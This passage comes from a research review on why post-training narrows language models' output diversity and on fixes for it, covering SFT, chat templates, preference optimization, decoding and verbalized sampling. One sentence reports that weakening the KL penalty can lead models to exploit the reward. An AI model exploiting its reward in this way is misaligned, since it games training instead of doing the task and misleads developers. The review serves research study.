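Here p is the target, b is the difference between the average fitted model and the target, and the variance measures how much the fits differ. The first two terms in the numerator can only increase the ratio. Suppose the target is 50/50, and half of the fits are 60/40 and the other half 40/60. The average fit matches the target, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50, so R is 1.04.

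The last term can be negative and outweigh the others. If the target is 90/10 and the model is still at its initial 50/50, R is 0.61 and the model is too varied. Whether a model ends up too narrow or too varied depends on where it started, its target and how much data it was trained on.

To check this on human data, the researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, the ratios for all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

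These results are good evidence that SFT can undo narrowness when its examples reflect the full range of human answers. Developers seldom have such examples, because an SFT dataset often has only one answer per prompt, while a survey collects thousands of people's answers to the same question. Open-ended moral advice would also be much harder to sample adequately than short survey answers.

SFT can be just as effective at reducing variety. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always took one side of a question about cultural values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. Well before the end of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all the new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. The training used no preference data or reward, so one-sided examples are enough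 to remove a model's default variety on a value question.

Reasoning tasks provide further evidence that SFT reduces diversity. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT makes a single attempt more likely to be correct but rapidly lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct, and that later reinforcement learning doesn't restore that chance. Olmo 3 doesn't fit this pattern neatly. After SFT, its chance of solving a GSM8K problem at least once in sixteen attempts remained around 95 percent, and its chance on algebra problems rose slightly above the base model's. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal the loss, or Olmo's SFT examples may have taught it enough new mathematics to make up for the loss.

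### The chat template

Part of the narrowness that appears after SFT depends on the prompt format. Yun and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests in the full chat template and as bare instructions. The nine tasks included explaining everyday facts, finishing stories and inventing news. The bare instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from one dataset, the average distance between its answers doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it.

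One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had no preference training but showed the same gap on the same story task, scoring 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. The effect therefore doesn't require preference optimization, though preference optimization might strengthen it.

Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. Plain labels for the user and the assistant left more variety than the full template, but much less than the bare instruction. They also found that the template makes the model's choice of tokens more predictable early in an answer, when a story's direction is still open. They attribute the loss of variety to fine-tuning, which they say teaches the model to answer in a narrow way when it sees the layout of a dialogue.

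On that account, the template is more a trigger for behavior learned in SFT than a separate cause. The results fit this account well, but greater variety without a template isn't necessarily better. A tuned model given a bare instruction may behave more like a base model and give off-task answers, which would increase the distance between answers. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues found that performance on GSM8K and IFEval depended heavily on using the same format at inference as in fine-tuning.

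Some of the measured drop between stages may therefore come from the prompt rather than the weights. Testing every checkpoint with and without the template would show roughly how much each contributes.

### A lighthouse keeper called Elias

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one repeated pattern to the training documents behind it, which averages over many tasks can't reveal. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including names, jobs and one location, appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51 percent, and a character named Elias in more than a quarter.

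The fourth model belongs to the Olmo 3 family, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could count the same words in that data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

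Word frequency in published novels or the pretraining data cannot alone explain the pattern. The post-training data comes closer for the names, but the generated stories still contain "Elias" 46 times as often as that data does, and "lighthouse" about 300 times as often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. Many of the rest are fan fiction, and some contain adult material.

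The words become more common in the later stages, appearing in 3.0 percent of the stories used for SFT, 8.0 percent of those used for DPO and 10.9 percent of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno take this as a sign that small datasets can have a disproportionate influence when combined with powerful alignment algorithms. They speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave lighthouse stories as the safe choice.

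In theory, preference optimization can cause this much amplification. If a model wrote these stories 4 percent of the time after SFT, roughly their share of the data, reaching 88 percent would multiply their odds by about 180. With β = 0.1, the closed-form optimum produces this increase when the reward gap is 0.52, which corresponds to raters choosing the lighthouse story over another 63 percent of the time.

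The counts don't establish that this happened. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the accepted story. If Elias is just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs don't favour him, however often he appears. Their 4 percent is also a share of all stories, most of which probably answer specific requests. Fan fiction about a named character, for example, is unlikely to include a lighthouse keeper. The share could be far higher among responses to a bare "Write a story", in which case the model might be imitating its data fairly closely.

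Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would test their influence directly, but nobody has done so. Hamilton and Mimno sampled stories from only one Olmo model, but its developers have released the checkpoints from every stage. Giving each checkpoint the same five requests would be an easier test, and would show whether Elias first appears after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

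## Experiments that change the training to keep variety

If removing a suspected cause of diversity collapse restores variety, that cause was probably contributing to the collapse. A fix that only adds an incentive for variety is weaker evidence about the cause, because a large enough bonus for unusual answers would widen a model's output whatever had narrowed it. Many published fixes only add such an incentive, but they can still show that a loss of variety is reversible and how much quality drops when it is reversed.

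### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Slocum and colleagues separate the two parts of the KL penalty in Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives the entropy H(π) its own weight, written here as η:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\eta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

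Setting η equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Raising η while β stays fixed shrinks the effects of reward differences and of the reference model's preferences by the same factor. In the nurse example, if β = 0.1 and raters choose answer A (reporting the error) over each alternative 55 times in 100, ordinary RLHF gives A a probability of 83 percent and answer D (keeping the matter private) 3 percent. Raising η to 0.2 changes these to 57 and 10 percent, and increases the effective number of answers from 1.9 to 3.2. With η = 1 and a uniform reference model, the trained model would match the raters' split.

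Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with a DPO version of this objective. They compared it with ordinary DPO sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and on six of them it also beat sampling methods that exclude very improbable tokens. Quality still fell when η was very high.

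The drawback is clearer in mathematics. The same team trained another version of Mistral-7B and sampled up to 128 answers to each problem. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems with at least one correct answer, for DPO and for SPL with η/β = 1.1.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2 | 24.3 |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
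| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

SPL helped only when the model made many attempts at hard problems. A user who asks an easy question once would be noticeably worse off with it. When the researchers added min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are far less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, and SPL did best on the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult test.

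An entropy bonus would increase variety whatever the cause of collapse, so these results are only weak evidence about majority amplification in particular. Multiple-choice questions provide a better test. On these, DPO made the model's probabilities less accurate estimates of how often it was right, and raising η corrected this while accuracy stayed about the same. This is the expected result if the objective had exaggerated modest preferences. The most direct test would compare the model's probabilities for two answers with the share of raters who preferred each, but the SPL experiments did not include this comparison.

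### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues try to match the raters' proportions directly. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each answer, so the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)) and no longer depends on the reference model. This is SPL with η = 1 and β = 0. The bonus alone led to unnatural text, so they apply it only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold and use an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere.

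The experiments used PPO to train Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF. Success was measured by the KL divergence between the language model's and the reward model's relative preferences for two sampled answers to the same prompt, where lower is better. For Llama-2-7B, the average fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with the modified training, or about 29 percent. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68, or 41 percent.

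The second figure comes from a run in which the researchers divided the rewards by 0.1, so the target itself amplified majorities as strongly as standard RLHF does at β = 0.1. With the rewards at their original scale, the best improvement for OPT-1.3B was about 24 percent.

Matching raters' preferences between pairs of texts more closely did not make the output more varied either. Entropy was lower than with standard RLHF in all 18 settings the team tried across the two models. In the Llama-2-7B run that reached 1.57, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on text to which the reference model already gives high probability.

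### Equal shares for good answers

MARA, short for mode anchored reward augmentation, is the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose for both small reward gaps and a lopsided reference model. It changes the rewards and leaves the rest of the objective alone. A developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks one good answer z as an anchor, such as the one to which the reference model gives the highest probability. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

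$$r'(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Substituting this into the closed-form optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up equally probable. Suppose all four answers to the nurse's dilemma pass, A is the anchor and β = 0.1. Answer D was a quarter as probable as A under the reference model, so its reward rises by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. Each answer ends up with a probability of 25 percent.

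GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures, without using a separate measure of diversity in training. MARA worked with either direction of the KL penalty, which supports their diagnosis that the target distribution matters more than the direction.

However, MARA's target gives equal shares of probability to individual texts, so a position that can be worded in a thousand acceptable ways would get a thousand shares. MARA also relies heavily on the threshold. If the reward model mistakenly scores many strange texts above it, the target gives each of them as much probability as a good answer.

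Sinha and colleagues, who attribute collapse to maximizing expected reward, divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, so an outcome becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common. If that probability is treated as a constant when calculating the gradient, training without a KL penalty settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. For example, if two answers have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, each of the two gets a probability of one half. The method suits verifiable rewards better than Bradley-Terry rewards learned from preferences, because the latter have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of them would change the probabilities that training settles on without changing the raters' predicted choices.

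Weakening or replacing the KL penalty is a cruder option. *SAGE* reports that, in training with verifiable rewards, such changes can make a model more likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts, but that they often destabilize training and lead the model to exploit the reward or do worse on its first attempt.

### Choosing rarer answers for the pairs

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and change the pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduce a method called DivPO, which prefers rare answers among the good ones. Suppose a model has written five answers to the nurse's dilemma, with these invented scores:

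| Answer | Reward | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the error today, with reasons | 9.0 | −0.6 |
| 2. Give the colleague a day to report it, with reasons | 8.4 | −0.9 |
| 3. Keep it private and help her improve, with reasons | 7.9 | −1.2 |
| 4. Report it, with no reasons | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| 5. A digression about hospital food | 3.0 | −2.0 |

The rewards cover a range of 6 points. With a threshold of 20 percent, answers within 1.2 points of the top are candidates for the chosen answer (1, 2 and 3), and those within 1.2 points of the bottom are candidates for the rejected one (4 and 5). DivPO takes the least probable answer from the first group, which is 3, and the most probable from the second, which is 4. Ordinary DPO would usually pair the best answer, 1, with the worst, 5. If the reward model had scored answer 3 at 7.7, DivPO would have chosen answer 2 instead.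 A minority view therefore benefits only when the reward model rates it highly.

The first experiment asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward. When ordinary DPO trained on answers that the model generated during training, only 8.5 percent of the values in 10,000 outputs were unique. With DivPO the figure was 54.1 percent, at about the same quality. Because the rewards were equal, raters preferring one answer to another can't explain the low figure for DPO, just as it can't explain the collapse in the runs with 1s and 2s.

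DivPO's best-known result comes from the second experiment, in which models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With a 30 percent threshold, DivPO's lists were 74.6 percent more diverse than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4 percent lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each list. The stories written from DivPO's lists had only 15 percent more unique words than those from DPO's lists, and 6 percent more than those from the original model's own lists. Much of the variety in the keywords evidently disappeared when a model not trained with DivPO wrote the stories.

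### Bringing back the base model's answers

DivPO can only promote answers that the assistant still gives. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) argue that earlier training may have stopped the assistant from giving some good answers, so they look for those answers in the base model. For each prompt, their method, ReDiPO, collects 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the assistant. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping their subject. An AI judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score far below the assistant's average.

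ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar rewards. It measures an answer's diversity as one minus its similarity to the closest other answer, and labels the more diverse answer in each pair as chosen. It runs ordinary DPO on the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in diversity.

The main test was NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's ten answers to a prompt are meaningfully different. The researchers also ran ordinary DPO and their own version of DivPO for comparison.

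| Model | Base | Assistant | + DPO | + DivPO | + ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO raised the assistants' scores by 134, 33 and 44 percent, closing 55 to 72 percent of the gap to the base models. All three methods used the DPO loss, so the loss doesn't inevitably reduce variety, and the outcome depends on which answers the preference pairs reward.

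DivPO showed no gain here, but that doesn't necessarily contradict its earlier results. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested models on the same kind of request, whereas Samuel and colleagues trained them on general prompts and tested them on a separate benchmark. Variety may be harder to increase on tasks that differ from those used in training.

After training with ReDiPO, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74.3 to 68.4 percent, and Qwen3-4B's score on MTBench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, while OLMo-3-7B held steady or improved slightly on both. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell a little for all three models. Another method, which gives more weight to pairs with unusual chosen answers, produced more variety than ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B but let 29.6 percent of harmful requests succeed, compared with 7.5 percent for ReDiPO. These results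 come from single runs on small models, and training changed only a small set of added weights.

Samuel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using OLMo-3-7B. Choosing pairs at random lowered the score from 7.43 to 5.76, close to the assistant's 5.57, so adding the base model's answers to the pool isn't enough to produce most of the gain. Using those answers without rewriting them gave 6.64. None of these tests left out the base model's answers, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on those answers.

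Rewriting answers before training could remove rare positions on moral questions. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten answers per model and judged that the subject survived at least partly in 70 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B and in 87 to 93 percent for the other two models. But an assistant rewriting an answer that says to keep an error private might keep the subject and still end by recommending a report.

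### Keeping supervised fine-tuning from narrowing the model

Fixes to preference training leave the losses from SFT in place. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to prevent those losses by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Their work, done partly at Apple, treats the probability of an answer as

$$P(y\mid x)=\int R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)\,dz$$

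where z describes the content, R is the distribution over possible contents, and Q is the distribution of texts with that content. SFT should improve Q, but if the examples cover little ground it also narrows R.

In annotation-anchored training, developers begin each pretraining document with a short description of its topic, domain, main action and people. During SFT, they put a description of the example answer between the prompt and the answer, and exclude errors in predicting the description from the loss. SFT therefore trains the model to write good answers from a description, but doesn't directly train it on which description to choose. In use, the model first generates a description and then an answer that fits it. For the nurse's dilemma, it might choose "loyalty, privacy" one time in ten, as the base model would, even if every SFT example recommended a report. It would then have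 to write good advice for a position that appeared in no SFT example.

Springer and colleagues compared this method with standard SFT on four diversity benchmarks. In story writing, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85 percent of the diversity gap between standard SFT and the base model. Adding more examples made the stories less varied with standard SFT but more varied with annotations. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing a single cause, and it supports the view that narrow SFT examples reduce variety. The method is also the hardest of these fixes to adopt, because it changes pretraining. The experiments tested only SFT, so they don't show how much of the variety would survive preference optimization.

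The same team found that larger models lose more variety. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI judge labelled each story's location, genre, narrative structure and five other features, and the team measured variety as the entropy of these labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once made the assistants' stories more varied, though still less varied than the base models'. For Llama, it also kept variety roughly constant across model sizes.

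Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit narrow SFT data more closely. In their own SFT runs, models that fitted the data better wrote less varied stories. But the released Qwen and Llama assistants had also gone through preference training, so SFT alone may not explain why the larger ones were less varied. If the trend continues at larger sizes, results from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters may understate how much variety the largest assistants lose.

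### Variety on the surface

The main objection to these fixes is that they may increase measured variety without reducing deeper sameness. A paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) finds that emotional arcs and story openings remained collapsed in models trained to preserve diversity. Counts of unique words, like those in the DivPO experiments, would miss this. An average over eight story features might also miss it if names and places vary while the plot stays the same.

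Samuel and colleagues' examples give the objection some support. They asked Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game about a child lost underground, and the ordinary assistant kept describing the ghost of a lost child. After ReDiPO, its monsters included the Shattered Watcher, the Gloom-Spider and the Gloomshard. These are different creatures, but two of the names begin with "Gloom", and the Gloomshard still comes from the silence of a lost child. On a moral question, a model could likewise vary its judgments without varying the values behind them, for example by recommending all four options to the nurse and justifying each by the safety of patients.

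Of these methods, only SPL seems to have been tested on contested questions. Slocum and colleagues had models write 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. GPT-4o mini rated each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). For the typical statement, SPL with η/β = 2 produced a wider spread of ratings than DPO. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.4 also widened the spread, but the text was much less coherent.

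A wider spread of ratings may not reflect a wider range of views. One response from DPO at the higher temperature turns into fragments of code and several languages, yet the judge rated it "strongly agree". SPL's text is more readable, which makes its spread more credible. But on the statement about always supporting one's country, right or wrong, the printed SPL and DPO responses both received a 2 and both recommend loyalty with criticism. The researchers did not compare the spread with opinion in any population or examine the reasons the models gave.

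| Suspected cause | Fix | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward gaps become near-certainty | Soft Preference Learning | Better trade-off than higher temperature; more hard problems solved in 128 attempts | Fewer correct first attempts, mainly on easier problems |
| Pull of the reference model | Preference matching | Closer to the reward model's preferences in two models, but lower entropy | Longer and less predictable text |
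| Small reward gaps and a lopsided reference model | MARA | Higher quality and diversity in language and chemistry models | Relies on a well-chosen threshold |
| Pairs that ignore rarity | DivPO | Large gains on personas and keywords, small gains on stories, none in a later comparison | 6.4 percent lower reward on keywords |
| Good answers missing from the assistant's samples | ReDiPO | 33 to 134 percent more distinct answers in three models | Weaker instruction following in one model and conversation in another |
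| Narrow SFT examples | Annotation-anchored training | About 85 percent of the gap closed in story writing | Requires changes to pretraining |

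## Experiments with sampling and prompting

People who can't retrain a model can still change how they sample from it or prompt it. If either change restores diversity, the trained model must still be able to produce the missing answers.

Temperature is the most familiar such control. Sampling whole answers at temperature T means raising each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Applied to the closed-form optimum, this gives

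$$\pi_T(y)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y)^{1/T}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}$$

At T = 1/β, the reward has the same effect as it would with β = 1. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, training turns a 60/40 split among raters into 98/2, and a temperature of 10 restores 60/40. Setting the whole-answer temperature to T = γ would also undo the sharpening from typicality bias. In the example with γ = 3, a temperature of 3 returns the nurse's four options from 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent to the original 40, 30, 20 and 10.

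Raising the temperature only approximately recovers the raters' split when the reference model isn't uniform. If the reference model gives the majority's answer 80 percent of the time, a temperature of 10 produces a 63/37 split, which is much closer to the raters' split than to the reference model's. A high temperature also makes bad answers more likely. Suppose the reference model is uniform and an answer's reward is 3 points below the best one's. At β = 0.1, the trained model almost never gives that answer, but at a temperature of 10 it becomes 5 percent as likely as the best answer. A thousand such answers would together be 50 times as likely as the best one.

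### One token at a time

Ordinary sampling software applies the temperature formula to each token as the model writes, because applying it to whole answers would require the probabilities of all possible texts. Raising the temperature therefore makes every token less predictable, including those that merely keep a sentence grammatical.

Suppose a model chooses between two pieces of advice at a single token, with probabilities of 98 and 2 percent. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the probability of the less likely advice to about 7 percent. But if a thousand unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1 percent at each of the other tokens in the answer, the same change raises that to 9 percent. The chance that a 100-token answer avoids all of them falls from about 90 percent to less than 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Janus saw when raising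 text-davinci-002's temperature.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, measured this trade-off with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct answers. They counted only answers at least 95 percent as good as the model's usual answers to the same prompt. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they raised the temperature from 1 to 3 and limited each choice to the ten most likely tokens. The score rose from 2.41 to 3.28 on open-ended chat requests but fell from 5.25 to 3.07 on stories. When they raised the limit to twenty tokens, the story score fell to 0.44 because few stories were still good enough to count.

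Some answers are so dominant that no available temperature would make the alternatives common. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Since each answer is one token, temperature does act on whole answers here. The log-odds of A over B were 14.75, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which B would still appear less than once in a thousand draws. Geng and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't let users adjust temperature at all when reasoning is on.

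Min-p sampling can make a high temperature safer, but it filters tokens only by their relative probability, so it can't separate rare opinions from rare mistakes. In the example above, a cut-off at one tenth of the most likely token's probability would remove all the unsuitable tokens. It would also remove the minority's advice, which is only about a fiftieth as likely as the majority's.

Another approach uses the base model to influence the assistant's output during generation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this conformative decoding and tests it on story writing. A weight γ (unrelated to the exponent in the typicality formula) controls the base model's influence. Higher values are meant to give more diversity, and the experiment used a neutral 0.5. The method needs both models' token probabilities, so it is of little use to people who can reach an assistant only through a company's website.

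### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling needs no access to token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in the paper that attributes diversity collapse to typicality bias. The method adds an instruction before a user request such as "Write a short story about a bear". The instruction tells the model to write five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. The model writes all five responses in one reply, so generating thirty stories takes six replies. A person or program can draw one response from each reply.

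To explain the method, Zhang and colleagues suppose that a collapsed model gives whichever reply is most likely under its base model. If someone asks for a joke about coffee, that reply is a single stock joke. If the request is for five jokes with probabilities, the most likely reply is a whole list, which they argue can approximate the distribution the base model learned. In the nurse example, a model might return the same four options at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent every time, but a program drawing from that list according to those probabilities would still recommend keeping the matter private one time in ten.

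The argument for verbalized sampling assumes that the most likely list has the right contents, which is plausible only for some topics. Plenty of text compares US states by size or popularity, but hardly any assigns percentages to the ways a nurse might respond to a colleague's mistake. By the same argument, verbalized sampling could work just as well if narrow SFT examples or a small β caused the collapse, so its success is not evidence for typicality bias.

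Zhang and colleagues report that the method produced poems, stories and jokes with 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of those from direct requests. Larger models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions. Asking for several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, though less in the larger models.

The same team compared prompts at each training stage of Tulu-3 70B, again with poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 percent. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed near 30 percent from SFT onwards, while the score for direct requests roughly halved at DPO. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept about 67 percent of the base model's score and direct requests kept 24 percent. DPO therefore seems to have made varied poems less likely as single replies without removing the model's ability to write them. Most of the gap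 between verbalized sampling and the base model was already there after SFT.

The two-thirds figure compares diversity scores, and two sets of poems can have similar scores without sharing any ideas, so it doesn't show that two thirds of the base model's poems came back. The base model's score also comes from separate draws, some of which may not be poems, while a model writing five poems in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them.

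A comparison with training text comes closer to testing whether the method recovers what the base model learned. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, averaged those probabilities over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.12, while direct requests kept returning a few states such as California and Texas. On 40 questions of this type, verbalized sampling also covered more of the correct answers than direct requests, and almost none of its answers were wrong. But Claude's actual training data isn't public, and the model may have produced similar probabilities simply because it knows which states are prominent.

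### What the stated probabilities add

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt in two ways, by asking for several answers and for their probabilities. A request for a plain list makes only the first change. Zhang and colleagues included a plain-list request in their human study, in which raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
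|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for 93 percent of the improvement, so the probabilities added very little. For stories, the list alone accounts for only 6 percent. The probabilities also helped somewhat when the team used the prompts to write mathematics problems and fine-tuned small models on those problems. The models' average accuracy on three tests was 30.6 percent with problems from direct requests, 34.3 percent with plain lists and 36.1 percent with verbalized sampling.

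The creative-writing tests scored all the listed answers regardless of their stated probabilities, so any benefit from asking for probabilities must come from how the request changes the list. It may lead the model to include answers it rates as unusual, but these comparisons don't establish that.

Plain lists can do better than lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* measured what share of the valid answers to simple questions a model gave when it could list up to 100. GPT-4o covered 93 percent when asked only for all the answers, and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92 and 94 percent, respectively. For GPT-4o, the placement of the instruction mattered more. Moving it to the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put theirs, lowered coverage to 76 percent for the plain list and 78 percent for the list with probabilities.

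Geng and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of models from 2026. The table gives the effective number of distinct answers of adequate quality for each model. These figures are based on 256 answers per prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 512 for GPT-OSS-120B and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab.

| Task and model | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
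|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.84 | 7.87 | 4.10 |
| Chat, GPT-5.5 | 1.94 | 7.19 | 5.11 |
| Chat, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.62 | 10.27 | 7.49 |
| Chat, Inkling | 2.75 | 13.69 | 4.15 |
| Stories, Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.53 | 5.65 | 6.91 |
| Stories, GPT-5.5 | 5.27 | 6.63 | 8.18 |
| Stories, GPT-OSS-120B | 6.26 | 3.90 | 6.43 |
| Stories, Inkling | 6.39 | 3.71 | 6.71 |

For chat, verbalized sampling produced 1.5 to 2.9 times the variety of direct requests, so the original finding holds for newer models. Plain lists produced even more variety. For stories, verbalized sampling did better than plain lists because more of its stories passed the quality check. With Opus 4.8, 47 percent passed, compared with 19 percent from plain lists and 80 percent from direct requests. Before that check, the stories from plain lists were at least as varied as those from verbalized sampling in all four models.

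Geng and colleagues attribute the strength of plain lists partly to tuning the number of answers per list. If the two prompts used lists of different lengths, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

They also tried greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token and so gives essentially the same reply every time. This is close to the completely collapsed model in Zhang and colleagues' explanation. On chat with GPT-OSS, verbalized sampling's score fell from 6.07 to 3.83, still above the 2.41 for 128 normally sampled answers to direct requests. One fixed list therefore held more distinct answers than 128 separate draws, as the explanation predicts. With Inkling, however, the score fell to 1.69, below the 2.54 for direct requests. On stories it fell below 1 for every model they tried, because many replies became nonsense. Much of the method's variety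 evidently comes from ordinary randomness between lists, which the explanation leaves out.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

The success of lists fits a broader finding that tuned models can write out a distribution much more accurately than they can sample from it. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions, including a fair coin and an uneven choice among five options. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and output probabilities. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has an error of 0.30.

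The team tried eight ways of asking for one answer per call, including telling the model about its bias, showing it examples and having it reason step by step. The average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked for the whole distribution in one call, the error fell to 0.03, whether the model gave 20 example draws or stated probabilities. Stating probabilities didn't reduce the error further because a list can express unequal probabilities by repeating items. The error also depended on the length of the list. With one item it was as large as in ordinary sampling, and with five it was at most 0.20 on each of the four targets they tested this way.

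The 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt stated the target (for example, "70 percent A, 30 percent B") and the model mostly had to copy it. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o can't act on a stated probability from one call to the next, but it hardly tests whether the model knows any distribution that the prompt doesn't supply. Jang and colleagues' survey experiments test that better, because the model had to estimate the distribution itself.

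Reasoning about the procedure doesn't help much because the procedure itself needs a random number. In one of the eight prompts, the model picks a number between 0 and 1 and looks up the corresponding answer. GPT-4o's numbers weren't uniform, and on one target its answer matched the number it had picked only 20 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) also finds that models can't sample reliably even from simple distributions. The strongest models can do much better if they use a tool or work through a random-number algorithm, but this takes a lot of time and compute when a task needs many draws.

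The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how base models and their instruction-tuned versions choose numbers, and found that the tuned version chose less uniformly in all 15 usable pairs. For OLMo-2, Jang and colleagues report an average error of 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Mistral 7B's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe its tuning as SFT without RLHF.

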